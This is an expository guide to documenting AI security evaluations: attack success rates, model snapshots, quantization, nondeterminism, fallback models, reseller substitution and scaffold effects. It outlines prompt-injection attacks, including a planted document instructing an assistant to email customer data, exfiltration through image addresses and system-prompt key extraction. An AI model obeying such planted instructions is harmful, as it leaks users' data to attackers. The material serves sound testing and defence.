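# What an AI Security Evaluation Report Must Record

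## What an AI security evaluation tests and why its conditions matter

An AI security evaluation is a test in which people deliberately attack an AI system and count how often the attack works. Most of these attacks consist of text. A tester types a manipulative message into a chat window, or hides an instruction in a web page, an email or a file that the system will later read. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers all run such tests. (Tests of whether an AI can break into other people's computers are a separate field, although people often call both "AI security".)

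An AI security evaluation tests the target system, which is the whole application: the model, its prompts, the documents it can search, its safety filters and its tools. The result is usually a percentage, and it applies only to the system in the state in which it was tested. A new model version, an extra file in the search index or a ten-minute filter outage can change the result.

### The path of a request

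Suppose a company's support staff use an AI assistant that can search the company's internal documents and send email. An employee asks it about a customer's faulty printer.

The question, or user message, first goes to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and returns the results to it. The scaffold combines the question with a system prompt, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines as application-specific instructions from the developer or designer that typically come before other input and may carry more trust. A search component then searches the company's documents for relevant passages, and the scaffold adds the best matches to the prompt. This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets a company change what the model can draw on without retraining it.

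A safety filter may inspect the prompt before it reaches the model. The filter is a separate component, often a classifier or a second language model, that can pass, block or alter the text. Some applications send only the user's message through the filter, while others also send the retrieved passages.

The model then produces text, which may be an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a function, such as "send email", and fills in details such as the recipient and the body. The model cannot run the function itself, so the scaffold reads the call, tries to run the function and adds the outcome to the next prompt. This cycle may repeat several times before an answer is ready. A system that works in this loop is an agent. An output filter may check the draft answer before the reply appears on the employee's screen.

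Real products arrange these stages in different ways. In some, retrieval happens only when the model calls a search tool. Filters may run at several points or not at all.

### Ways to attack it

Everything the model reads arrives as one stream of text. According to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, many systems process instructions and data together, so the model may treat an attacker's text as a trusted instruction when it should only analyse it. An attack that exploits this weakness is called a prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the message. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in something the model will read, such as a document or a tool result, without interacting with the application. NIST notes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's own user.

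A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output, for instance by talking it out of a refusal. The categories overlap somewhat, since an attacker can put jailbreak techniques inside a planted document.

Data leakage occurs when a system exposes confidential information through an unauthorised channel. It is a result rather than a technique, and injection is one way to cause it. NIST describes several attacks that researchers have demonstrated or proposed. A model inside an email program could forward certain messages to an attacker's inbox. Injected instructions can make a model request a web address that the attacker controls, with the stolen data written into the address. Attackers may also be able to exploit the way chat windows display images, because loading an image means contacting the server that holds it.

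It is hard to say how common such attacks are outside the laboratory. The security foundation OWASP ranks the main risks to language-model applications and published its latest ranking in August (OWASP, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, though the count would also be low if the attack were rarer than practitioners fear. Either way, much of what anyone knows about the strength of a defence has to come from tests, so it matters a good deal how testers report them.

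### An attack that appears to fail

Suppose the company hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could use the support assistant to steal customer data. Customers can attach files to their support tickets, and the company keeps the attachments in the same collection that the assistant searches, so an outsider can add documents to that collection. The tester writes a short guide to fixing a printer fault and, in the middle of it, includes an instruction to email a fictitious customer's record to an outside address. The tester attaches the guide to a ticket, waits for the search index to update, and then, acting as an employee, asks the assistant about the printer fault.

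The set-up is plausible. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

A sensible answer about printers comes back. The tester checks the mail server, finds that no email has gone out, and notes that the attack failed. At least five different courses of events would have left the same empty outbox:

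- The search never returned the planted guide, so the model never saw the instruction.
- A safety filter recognised the instruction and blocked it.
- The filter crashed and let the text through unchecked, and the model itself refused to obey.
- The model did obey and called the email tool, but the tool failed.
- The record left by another route, for example inside the address of an image in the reply, and the tester looked only at the outbox.

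The company ought to draw a different conclusion from each of these cases. If the filter worked, the company has some evidence for keeping it. If the filter crashed, the model's refusal was the only defence left, and the model may answer differently next time. If the email tool failed, only delivery stopped the attack, which will succeed once the tool is repaired. In the last case, the data has already leaked.

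The first possibility is easy to overlook because testers tend to assume that the model read the document they planted. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) examines that assumption. In its experiments, an altered document reaches the model only if it gets through the search and then a reranker, which re-scores the search results. The paper criticises a protocol in which testers measure only whether the attacker's content appears in the final answer and assume that the document got through the earlier stages.

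Only a log of the system's internal activity during that attempt, not the tester's note, could show which of the five happened.

### Trials, runs and the attack success rate

A trial is one attempt at one attack. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term the same way in its engineering guidance and explains that multiple trials are needed because a model's outputs vary from one attempt to the next. A run is a set of trials under one fixed configuration. After each trial, a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple rule (such as "an email to the outside address left the server"), or another language model that applies written criteria. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, under a stated rule for counting attempts.

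A little notation shows where the conditions enter. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the response of a system L to a prompt P as R = L(P; φ). Here φ stands for the configuration: the system prompt, the temperature (a setting that governs how random the output is) and whatever else controls the system. The judge is a function J, which takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With a single attempt at each of n goals, the attack success rate is then

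ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ); Pᵢ)

With several attempts at each goal, testers also need a rule for turning the attempts into one verdict.

Chouldechova and colleagues omit the configuration φ from their formulas when they consider only one configuration. This is harmless in algebra, but the omission matters when someone quotes a percentage on its own. For the support assistant, φ would have to include the document collection, the filter and the email tool's permissions, as well as the model's own settings.

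The judge J is also a stand-in. It represents the success criteria that a perfectly informed expert would apply, which the same paper calls s, and the two can disagree. If the customer's record leaked through an image address but the tester's rule covered only email, then s gives 1, J gives 0, and the measured rate is too low. Criteria can also be exact without being useful. The paper's example is a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable behaviour. Anyone could apply this rule without error, but it would measure nothing of interest.

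### The run record, the trial log and the report

Testers can write down what happened at three levels of detail. In the case of the support assistant they would hold roughly the following.

| Document | Covers | Contents for the support assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run record | Settings that hold for every trial in a run | Model version, system prompt, document collection and search settings, filter settings, tool permissions, the judge's rule |
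| Trial log | Events in a single trial | The question, the passages that the search returned, the filter's verdict or error, the model's output, each tool call and its outcome, the reply, the score |
| Report | The run or runs as a whole | Number of trials, attack success rate, the attacks in outline, the tester's conclusions |

Some evaluation software already records settings, aggregate results and individual samples separately. UK AISI's *Log Files*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework Inspect, describes a single file that starts with the task, model, generation settings and aggregate results, followed by a list of samples, each with its own input, output and score. Because full files can reach several gigabytes, users can open only the header, which contains the metadata and overall scores but no samples. Readers of a published report see at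 most what is in that header.

The run record and the trial log cannot replace each other. A tester may correctly write "input filter enabled" in the run record even if the filter crashed in the one trial that mattered. A complete log of one trial might show that the filter let a document through, but not how strict the filter's settings were or whether they were the same the day before.

### What people need from a result

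A security result is meaningful to the extent that people can interpret, diagnose and reproduce it, and compare it with other results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets out similar purposes and also stresses that results should be useful for deployment decisions.

To interpret a result, readers need to know what was tested. "The assistant resisted the attack" could describe one careless attempt or the hundredth rewording of a good one. ISED distinguishes testing a single try from testing what happens when users phrase the same request in hundreds of different ways, and recommends that evaluators make clear which situation they mean. Readers also need to know what the attacker was able to do. If an assistant resists a customer who can only attach files, that is little evidence that it would resist an employee who can edit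 the system prompt.

Diagnosis means finding out which component produced the outcome. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related kind of test, which measures how well AI agents solve hacking puzzles. Each agent attempted 40 puzzles ten times, and the scores were unexpectedly low. Refusals had probably lowered the scores, which could otherwise be read as a lack of skill. In a sample of the logs, the researchers found agents that had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only a few of these cases because the models refused in varied language, so the team built a classifier that assessed whole transcripts. In a security test, misreading the cause can make a system look safer than it is, because a low attack success rate can come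 from a broken tool rather than a sound defence.

A second tester reproduces a result by rebuilding the conditions and obtaining a similar rate. The wording of individual replies will differ because model outputs vary, but the rate over many trials should agree within the limits of chance. The tester needs the attack itself and, above all, the run record. A company that can reproduce a leak can check whether a repair has worked, even if it doesn't know which component is at fault. Even a reproducible result can become outdated. NIST notes that evaluations measure vulnerability at a particular moment, and that the assessment may change when new attacks appear or the model improves.

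Comparing results requires more documentation than any other use of them, because the records must cover both evaluations. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that tries two jailbreaks on one system and gets success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The first clearly succeeded more often under those particular attacks, settings and verdicts, but calling it the better jailbreak is a claim about attacks that nobody has run yet. As a medical parallel, the paper notes that no one would accept a new treatment as superior because its two-year survival rate beat the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. Mismatches of this kind are common in published attack success rates. According to the paper, a comparison is meaningful if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity.

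Chance also affects scores. ISED gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, for which the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent. Another model that scores 87 percent may be no better.

Larger samples reduce that uncertainty, but they don't correct for a mismatch in conditions. Suppose the company installs a new filter, the tester repeats a few hundred attacks on the support assistant, and the success rate drops from 30 percent to 10 percent. The drop is too large to be luck. But if a colleague rebuilt the search index between the two runs, and the planted guides no longer rank high enough to reach the model, the filter may have contributed nothing. The tester can find this out only if both run records include the state of the index.

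## Identifying the model that answered

The run record for the support assistant starts with the model. A product name such as "GPT-4o", which many testers would enter there, is usually an alias that the provider can point at a new version at any time. A snapshot is one fixed version, and its identifier often includes a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI has offered at least three snapshots of GPT-4o, so two testers who both write "GPT-4o" may have attacked different models, and they can't tell from the name alone.

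### How often researchers leave the model unidentified

In *Chasing Shadows*, a paper for the NDSS security symposium of February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured how common this is. They collected all 72 papers that tested the security of language models or relied on them for security work, from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls, such as unverified labels produced by a model or test data that had leaked into training. Two people reviewed each paper independently before comparing notes. Every paper had at least one pitfall, fully or partly, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

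The most common pitfall was "model ambiguity", where a paper gives too little detail to identify the model. It was fully present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in nine more, and none of these papers discussed it.

Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in the system prompts of several models, with an instruction to keep it confidential. They then made about 1,000 attempts per model to extract the key, using 16 types of attack, and counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the output. The success rate was 4.63% for one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) and 16.11% for the next, newer one (0125). A reader told only that the model was "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could be wrong about the attack success rate by a factor of more than three.

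The other models varied less. Two GPT-4 snapshots scored 9.56% and 8.05%, and three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots ranged from 1.81% to 2.31%. With 1,000 attempts each, differences of that size could be chance, so the GPT-3.5 Turbo results are the main evidence. The team found further support in a second experiment, where they rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech whose description named only "GPT-4". The method caught 82% of the hateful posts with one snapshot and 41% with another.

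These models are all old, and the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Evertz and colleagues present the case studies as illustrations, not general effect sizes. But providers still update models without changing their names, so the mechanism remains.

### What to write instead of a name

The table contrasts entries that leave the model open with entries that narrow it down.

| Item | Too vague | Usable |
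| --- | --- | --- |
| Version, hosted model | "GPT-4o" | The dated snapshot |
| Version, downloadable model | "Llama 3.1 8B" | Repository, commit and a hash of the weight files |
| Provider and endpoint | "via API" | The company running the model, the address called, any reseller in between |
| Access date | "2026" | Start and end of the run, with a time for each trial |
| Numerical precision | "4-bit" | The format, and the tool and version that produced it |
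| Chat template | "default" | The template's text, with any date it inserts |
| Context limit | The advertised maximum | The limit in force, and what happens to text beyond it |
| Sampling | "temperature 0" | Temperature, top-p, seed, penalties, maximum output length |
| Reasoning effort | "default" | The value sent with the request |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. It is the strongest identifier on the list, but only someone who has the weight files can compute it. Downloadable models need one because their publishers also update them without changing the name. Microsoft, for instance, released a substantially improved Phi-3 mini under the existing name, although it documented the change.

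The provider matters even when the weights are public. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open-weight model has performed differently across providers, which is consistent with differences in templates, precision and serving software.

#### Precision

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit copy takes about a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit original. The rounding alters the model slightly, which can change its refusals. In the secret-key game, the Ollama version of CodeLlama 7B leaked the key in 18% of attempts without quantization and in 70% at 2 bits.

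In tests by Evertz and colleagues, the Ollama version of Llama 2 7B leaked least often at 2 bits (1.6%), although they interpret their results as a sign that heavily quantized models are more vulnerable. At 4 bits, the Ollama version leaked in 4% of attempts, while the version from another source, TheBloke, leaked in 30%.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers a likely reason for such disorder. Kaya compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. Given 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance rate is not clearly an improvement. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of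 a compliant reply. The original went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the copy in 24.2%.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors, or replacing them with random noise of equal size, produced an average effect close to zero. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, which "4-bit" does not specify. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M from the llama.cpp software, did not shift either model.

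*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports a similar spread in Qwen3-4B, which complied with 14.67% of unsafe requests at 16-bit precision, 19.00% in a 4-bit integer format and 11.00% under AWQ, another quantization method. With 300 prompts per setting, the difference between either quantized build and the 16-bit original may well be chance, but the difference between the two quantized builds is harder to attribute to chance. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, measured compliance rose from 57% to 78% in the 4-bit integer format, but 42% of the replies had become repetitive loops, so much of the rise probably came from incoherent replies.

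#### Template, context limit and sampling

A chat template is the pattern of markers that turns a conversation into the single text a model reads. The template for Llama-3.2-3B includes a date, which Kaya held constant to keep the runs comparable. If a tester doesn't do this, the prompt may change slightly every day.

The context limit is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and software often cuts off whatever exceeds it. Evertz and colleagues found that about half of the vulnerable functions in three standard datasets were longer than 512 tokens, a limit that applied to models in several of the papers they reviewed. If the cut removes the flawed code, the model can't find the flaw. In the support assistant, the same kind of cut could remove the planted instruction, and the attack would fail even though no defence had stopped it.

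Sampling settings govern how software picks each token. The model gives every possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, and the temperature T converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and "temperature zero" conventionally means always taking that token. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens. A seed is the starting value for the random number generator.

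Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one verdict (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) across the 20 settings. At temperature 1, changing only the seed altered the verdict on 13% to 24% of prompts. Verdicts on individual prompts are therefore much less stable than a single test suggests. An average over hundreds of prompts is steadier because many of the changes cancel out.

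Some newer models don't let testers control these settings directly. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accepts neither temperature nor top-p and adjusts its reasoning length automatically. The customer can influence that length only through an effort setting. More reasoning could give a model more opportunity to detect an injected instruction, or more steps in which to act on it. Because it is hard to predict whether more reasoning helps or hurts, there is good reason to record the effort setting.

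### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Hosted models often return different text for the same prompt, even when the software always takes the top token. In Larsen's experiment, the verdict on 5% to 12% of prompts changed between seeds at temperature zero, where the seed should have no effect. Some of these changes came from the judge, which did not always score identical text the same way. The rest probably came from arithmetic.

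Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations per token. The order can change from one run to the next because servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the software chooses an order that suits the size of the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out this explanation, which comes from Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. The computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the customer doesn't control which other requests are in it.

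The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. Once the model picks a different token, everything after it can diverge. Since the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses, one near-tie there can turn a refusal into compliance.

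Hardware and number format affect the size of the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, and found the top token's probability several times less stable in BF16. A report that records "16-bit" therefore also needs to name the format.

Testers who run a model themselves can remove most of this variation. Using the same weights and software, Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models, and every reply matched the original token for token. On shared servers, batch-invariant routines can keep the order of addition fixed, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt them. Fixing the seed is not enough, because the seed controls only the random choice among tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference* still found occasional divergences over thousands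 of completions generated with fixed seeds on OpenAI's API.

On a hosted model, a leak that fails to recur on the second attempt may therefore still have been real.

### The model requested and the model served

A tester can record the right snapshot and still receive answers from another model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers that can decline a request, for example on cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's own apps then automatically send the declined request to a less capable model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page about a related model, says that the app labels the reply with the name of the model that answered and keeps using that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

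The API, through which most evaluations run, behaves differently. As Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, a declined request by default returns a successful response whose `stop_reason` field contains "refusal". Customers who want an answer anyway can name up to three fallback models. The API then retries the request within the same call and returns a single response, with three traces of what happened:

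- The `model` field names the model that produced the returned message.
- A `fallback` block marks where one model's output gives way to another's.
- The `usage.iterations` list records every attempt, including the declined one.

Software can log the wrong model in two cases. If a reply is streamed and the classifier intervenes partway through, the opening message has already named Fable 5, so software that reads only that message will record the wrong model. After a fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses contain no `fallback` block, because no model declined anything on that turn. In both cases, the `usage.iterations` list shows which model answered.

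The tester's own code may not show which model answered either. A later page, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes a "default" mode in which Anthropic's recommendations determine the fallback, so the request need not name one. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the refusal instead, so a tester who sends hundreds of attacks at once could see more refusals than one who sends them slowly.

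Suppose the support assistant runs on Fable 5 with a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, and the tester makes 200 attempts. Fable 5 answers 140 of them and leaks data in 7 (5%). Opus 4.8 answers the other 60 and leaks data in 15 (25%). The overall rate is 22 out of 200, or 11%. This is a fair figure for the assistant as deployed, but it describes neither model. The separate rates don't compare the models fairly either, since Opus 4.8 received only the attacks that a classifier had flagged. To calculate those rates at all, the tester needs each trial log to record which model answered.

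These numbers are invented, but fallbacks could plausibly make up a large share of responses in a security test. For ordinary use, LiteLLM cites an Anthropic figure of fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. Attack prompts are much closer than ordinary prompts to what the classifiers are meant to detect, and Anthropic acknowledges that even benign technical work sometimes triggers the classifiers.

Evaluation software has started to record which model answered. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page of the Inspect documentation, the framework records both the requested and the serving model for each response and counts the fallbacks in each sample. The page also warns that a refusal without a fallback typically scores zero, the same as a real failure at the task. In a test of resistance to attack, that zero would make the model look robust when a classifier had blocked the request. Testers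 can set Inspect to stop with an error on refusals. They may also want a run without fallbacks, because the API doesn't report the category of a refusal once another model has answered.

### Detecting substitution and silent changes

The provider fills in the `model` field, so a dishonest reseller can put any name in it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the originals are unavailable. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They audited 24 endpoints at three of these services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and matches the answers to known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the audit. One that claimed to be GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

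The safety results also differed. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. A researcher using a reseller would have underestimated the danger. The fingerprinting tool still identified all three endpoints as Gemini-2.5-flash, so a fingerprint match did not guarantee the same behaviour. The resellers may have changed settings or added a hidden prompt, or the tool may have been wrong. In a trial with known models, it missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model.

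Other methods test whether two endpoints, or one endpoint on two dates, behave alike, without using a list of known models. Because even an unchanged model's answers vary, these methods compare distributions of answers rather than single replies.

#### Watching one endpoint over time

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used a very small probe. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and collected the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens. For each of n tokens they averaged the values in two sets of responses, ā⁽¹⁾ and ā⁽²⁾, and computed

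S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

To judge whether S is too large to be due to chance, the method pools the responses, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single additional training step. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. It found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

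When an API returns only text, testers can use sentinel questions, a fixed set of prompts that they repeat at intervals. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) picks prompts on which the model is almost tied between two tokens, so that a slight change in the weights visibly shifts the answers. This method costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. However, the prompts are specific to each model and may need replacing after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same general prompts for every endpoint.

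#### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted one

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, give a model simple prompts, such as asking it to pick a number at random. Models give some answers more often than others, and the pattern works as a fingerprint. An audit uses five prompts 50 times each, compares the answers with stored ones from a trusted endpoint, and combines the five comparisons into one test. The team tried it on 16 models, including several from 2026. For the four models whose costs they examined, the test gave the right verdict in more than 99.5% of cases, at under five cents per audit.

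A changed system prompt or sampling setting can also make the test flag a genuine model. This is less of a problem for a security tester, because a hidden prompt also changes the system being tested. The more serious weakness is that a reseller could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this. It scores how surprising each reply would be from the claimed model, adjusts for shifts that affect all the replies together (as a different temperature would), and counts the replies that are still outliers. With 200 requests and a substitute answering 10% of them, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, calibrated to allow the same legitimate variation, never detected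 it in the settings where the paper compared them. In one setting, API-TAIL never detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model. It also requires the claimed model's weights, which rules out proprietary models.

A clean result applies only to the period of the check because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, an endpoint that passes today may serve something else tomorrow. Testers who depend on a hosted model should therefore run the sentinel questions before, during and after the attacks, and keep the raw answers with the run record.

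## Recording the prompts and the scaffold

Two testers can attack the same snapshot with the same message and still give the model different text to read. The scaffold builds a new prompt for every call to the model, and the tester's message is often only a small part of it. For the support assistant, the text could come from all of these places:

| Source | Example | How it can change unnoticed |
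| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider instructions | Text added by the company that hosts the model | Customers may never see it |
| System prompt | "You assist the support team" | A developer edits it between runs |
| Tool descriptions | The email tool's purpose and input fields | Someone switches a tool on or rewords its description |
| Conversation history | Earlier questions, replies and tool results | The scaffold drops or summarises old turns |
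| Stored memory | "This employee prefers short answers" | It differs from one account to the next |
| The test's own wording | The question about the printer | The tester rephrases it |

Retrieved passages go into the prompt too and need records of their own.

Tool descriptions are easy to forget because they look like program code. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examines agents in which the scaffold inserts a structured description of each tool into the model's context. Rewording one of these descriptions changes the prompt, even if the system prompt stays the same.

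### One template, two prompts

Developers often store a system prompt as a template with blanks that the scaffold fills in for each user. Suppose version 14 of the support assistant's template reads:

> You assist the support team. Notes about this user: [memory]. Ask before sending any email.

The tester works from a new account, so the scaffold writes "none" in the blank. An employee who has used the assistant for months has a stored note, and the model reads:

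> You assist the support team. Notes about this user: send routine emails without asking. Ask before sending any email.

Both prompts come from template version 14. The second contradicts itself on the point that the planted printer guide exploits, and the attack may well succeed more often against it. If a report gives only "template version 14", the reader cannot tell which prompt the tester attacked.

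A report needs both the prompt template's version label and the exact final text of the prompt. The label leads to the template's edit history and shows who else uses it, while the final text shows what the model received. If the text is confidential or very long, the report can give its hash instead. Anyone who has the text can check it against the hash, but nobody can rebuild a long prompt from its hash, so the tester still has to keep the original. A prompt that contains the current time will have a different hash on every call, so it helps to hash the fixed parts separately.

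The order of the pieces matters as well as their wording. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the location of the injected text in the agent's surroundings. Moving the text from a random location to one the researchers' method ranked as promising raised the success rate from 25.6% to 34.7% on one test set and from 38.8% to 77.1% on another.

### What to record about the scaffold

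Many papers call the scaffold a "harness". *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) notes that a coding agent's harness also authorises actions, so two scaffolds can differ both in the input the model receives and in what happens after it responds.

The run record should include at least:

- the code commit, which identifies one saved state of the scaffold's code
- the list of tools, with their descriptions
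- the stopping rules, such as a maximum number of steps, tokens or minutes
- any sub-agents (further model calls to which the main agent hands part of the task), with their prompts

Dubois and colleagues give a filled-in example for their hacking puzzles. Their agents alternated between reasoning and acting, and had tools for running Bash and Python code. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, with no limit on actions or time. A low score would mean something different if the scaffold had stopped each agent after ten steps.

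Sometimes testers can't give every model the same scaffold. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of how well models find software flaws, ran Claude models through Anthropic's agent software, GPT models through OpenAI's and most of the others through a minimal shared scaffold. The paper lists each model's scaffold and warns that differences between models partly reflect the scaffolds, so readers can at least give the comparison less weight.

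### How much the system prompt changes the result

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, generated jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests against each of seven open models in its default setup. They then sent the same jailbreaks under five system prompts that each gave the model a personality trait, such as conscientiousness. None of these prompts was about safety, and the temperature was zero throughout.

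The LAA attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B on 2% of requests (1 in 50) by default and 58% (29 in 50) under the "conscientious" prompt. The AutoDAN attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. The falls are less surprising than the rises because the team had optimised the attacks against the default setup.

In other cases the prompt hardly mattered. LAA succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, whichever prompt was used. It already worked at least 92% of the time on these models by default, so it had little room to improve. Park and colleagues also found that at least one personality prompt raised the success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the highest of five noisy rates will often exceed a single rate by chance.

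A report must record the exact text of each prompt, not just a description, because wording can change the results. When a model paraphrased the "agreeable" prompt ten times, the average success rate against Llama-2-13B was 18.4%, compared with 6% for the original wording. Everyday role prompts that users had shared online also had large effects. In a setup with a default rate of 14%, a "philosophy tutor" prompt raised the rate by 50 percentage points and a "performance engineer" prompt lowered it by 10.

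*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports an even wider range across 11 models acting as email agents. Each model decided whether to follow or block the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten different system prompts. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first and 97% when it put efficiency first. A large effect was to be expected, because these prompts told the model how cautious to be about the decision being tested. Park and colleagues' result is more troubling for testers because they would not have expected a personality prompt to matter.

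Most of the models in both studies are small or old, and the effect on current frontier models could be smaller. Still, it seems sensible to treat each pairing of a model and a system prompt as a separate system. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) does this for one small model with 100 system prompts, testing each pairing on 2,622 attacks. Another option is to average over many wordings. Evertz and colleagues drew the system prompts for their secret-key game from a pool of 1,000 variations, so no single wording could decide the result. They also reviewed 72 security papers and found that prompt sensitivity affected, or probably affected, 23 of them, for instance because they used one fixed prompt for every model. Only five of the 23 discussed it.

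### How much the scaffold changes the result

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, asked coding agents to set up software projects whose documentation pointed to an untrusted source. In one comparison, they changed only the scaffold, keeping the model, files and request the same. The agent caught the attack in all 10 runs with the first scaffold and in 9 of 30 with the second. With a slightly different version of the attack, it caught 0 of 10 with the first and 10 of 10 with the second. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. A tester who had tried only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which scaffold was safer.

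Other experiments found smaller effects from changing the scaffold. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection against personal assistants with access to files and email. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40.0% of cases with the scaffold OpenClaw, 45.8% with NemoClaw and 48.6% with Nanobot. The paper describes 120 test cases, but the NemoClaw and Nanobot percentages fit 72 cases better, and with so few cases a gap of 8.6 points could easily be due to chance. Changing the model while keeping OpenClaw had a larger effect, with success rates from 40% to 75% across five models. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of about the same size between scaffolds, as attacks on coding agents succeeded 75% of the time with DeepSeek's scaffold and 65% with Claude Code.

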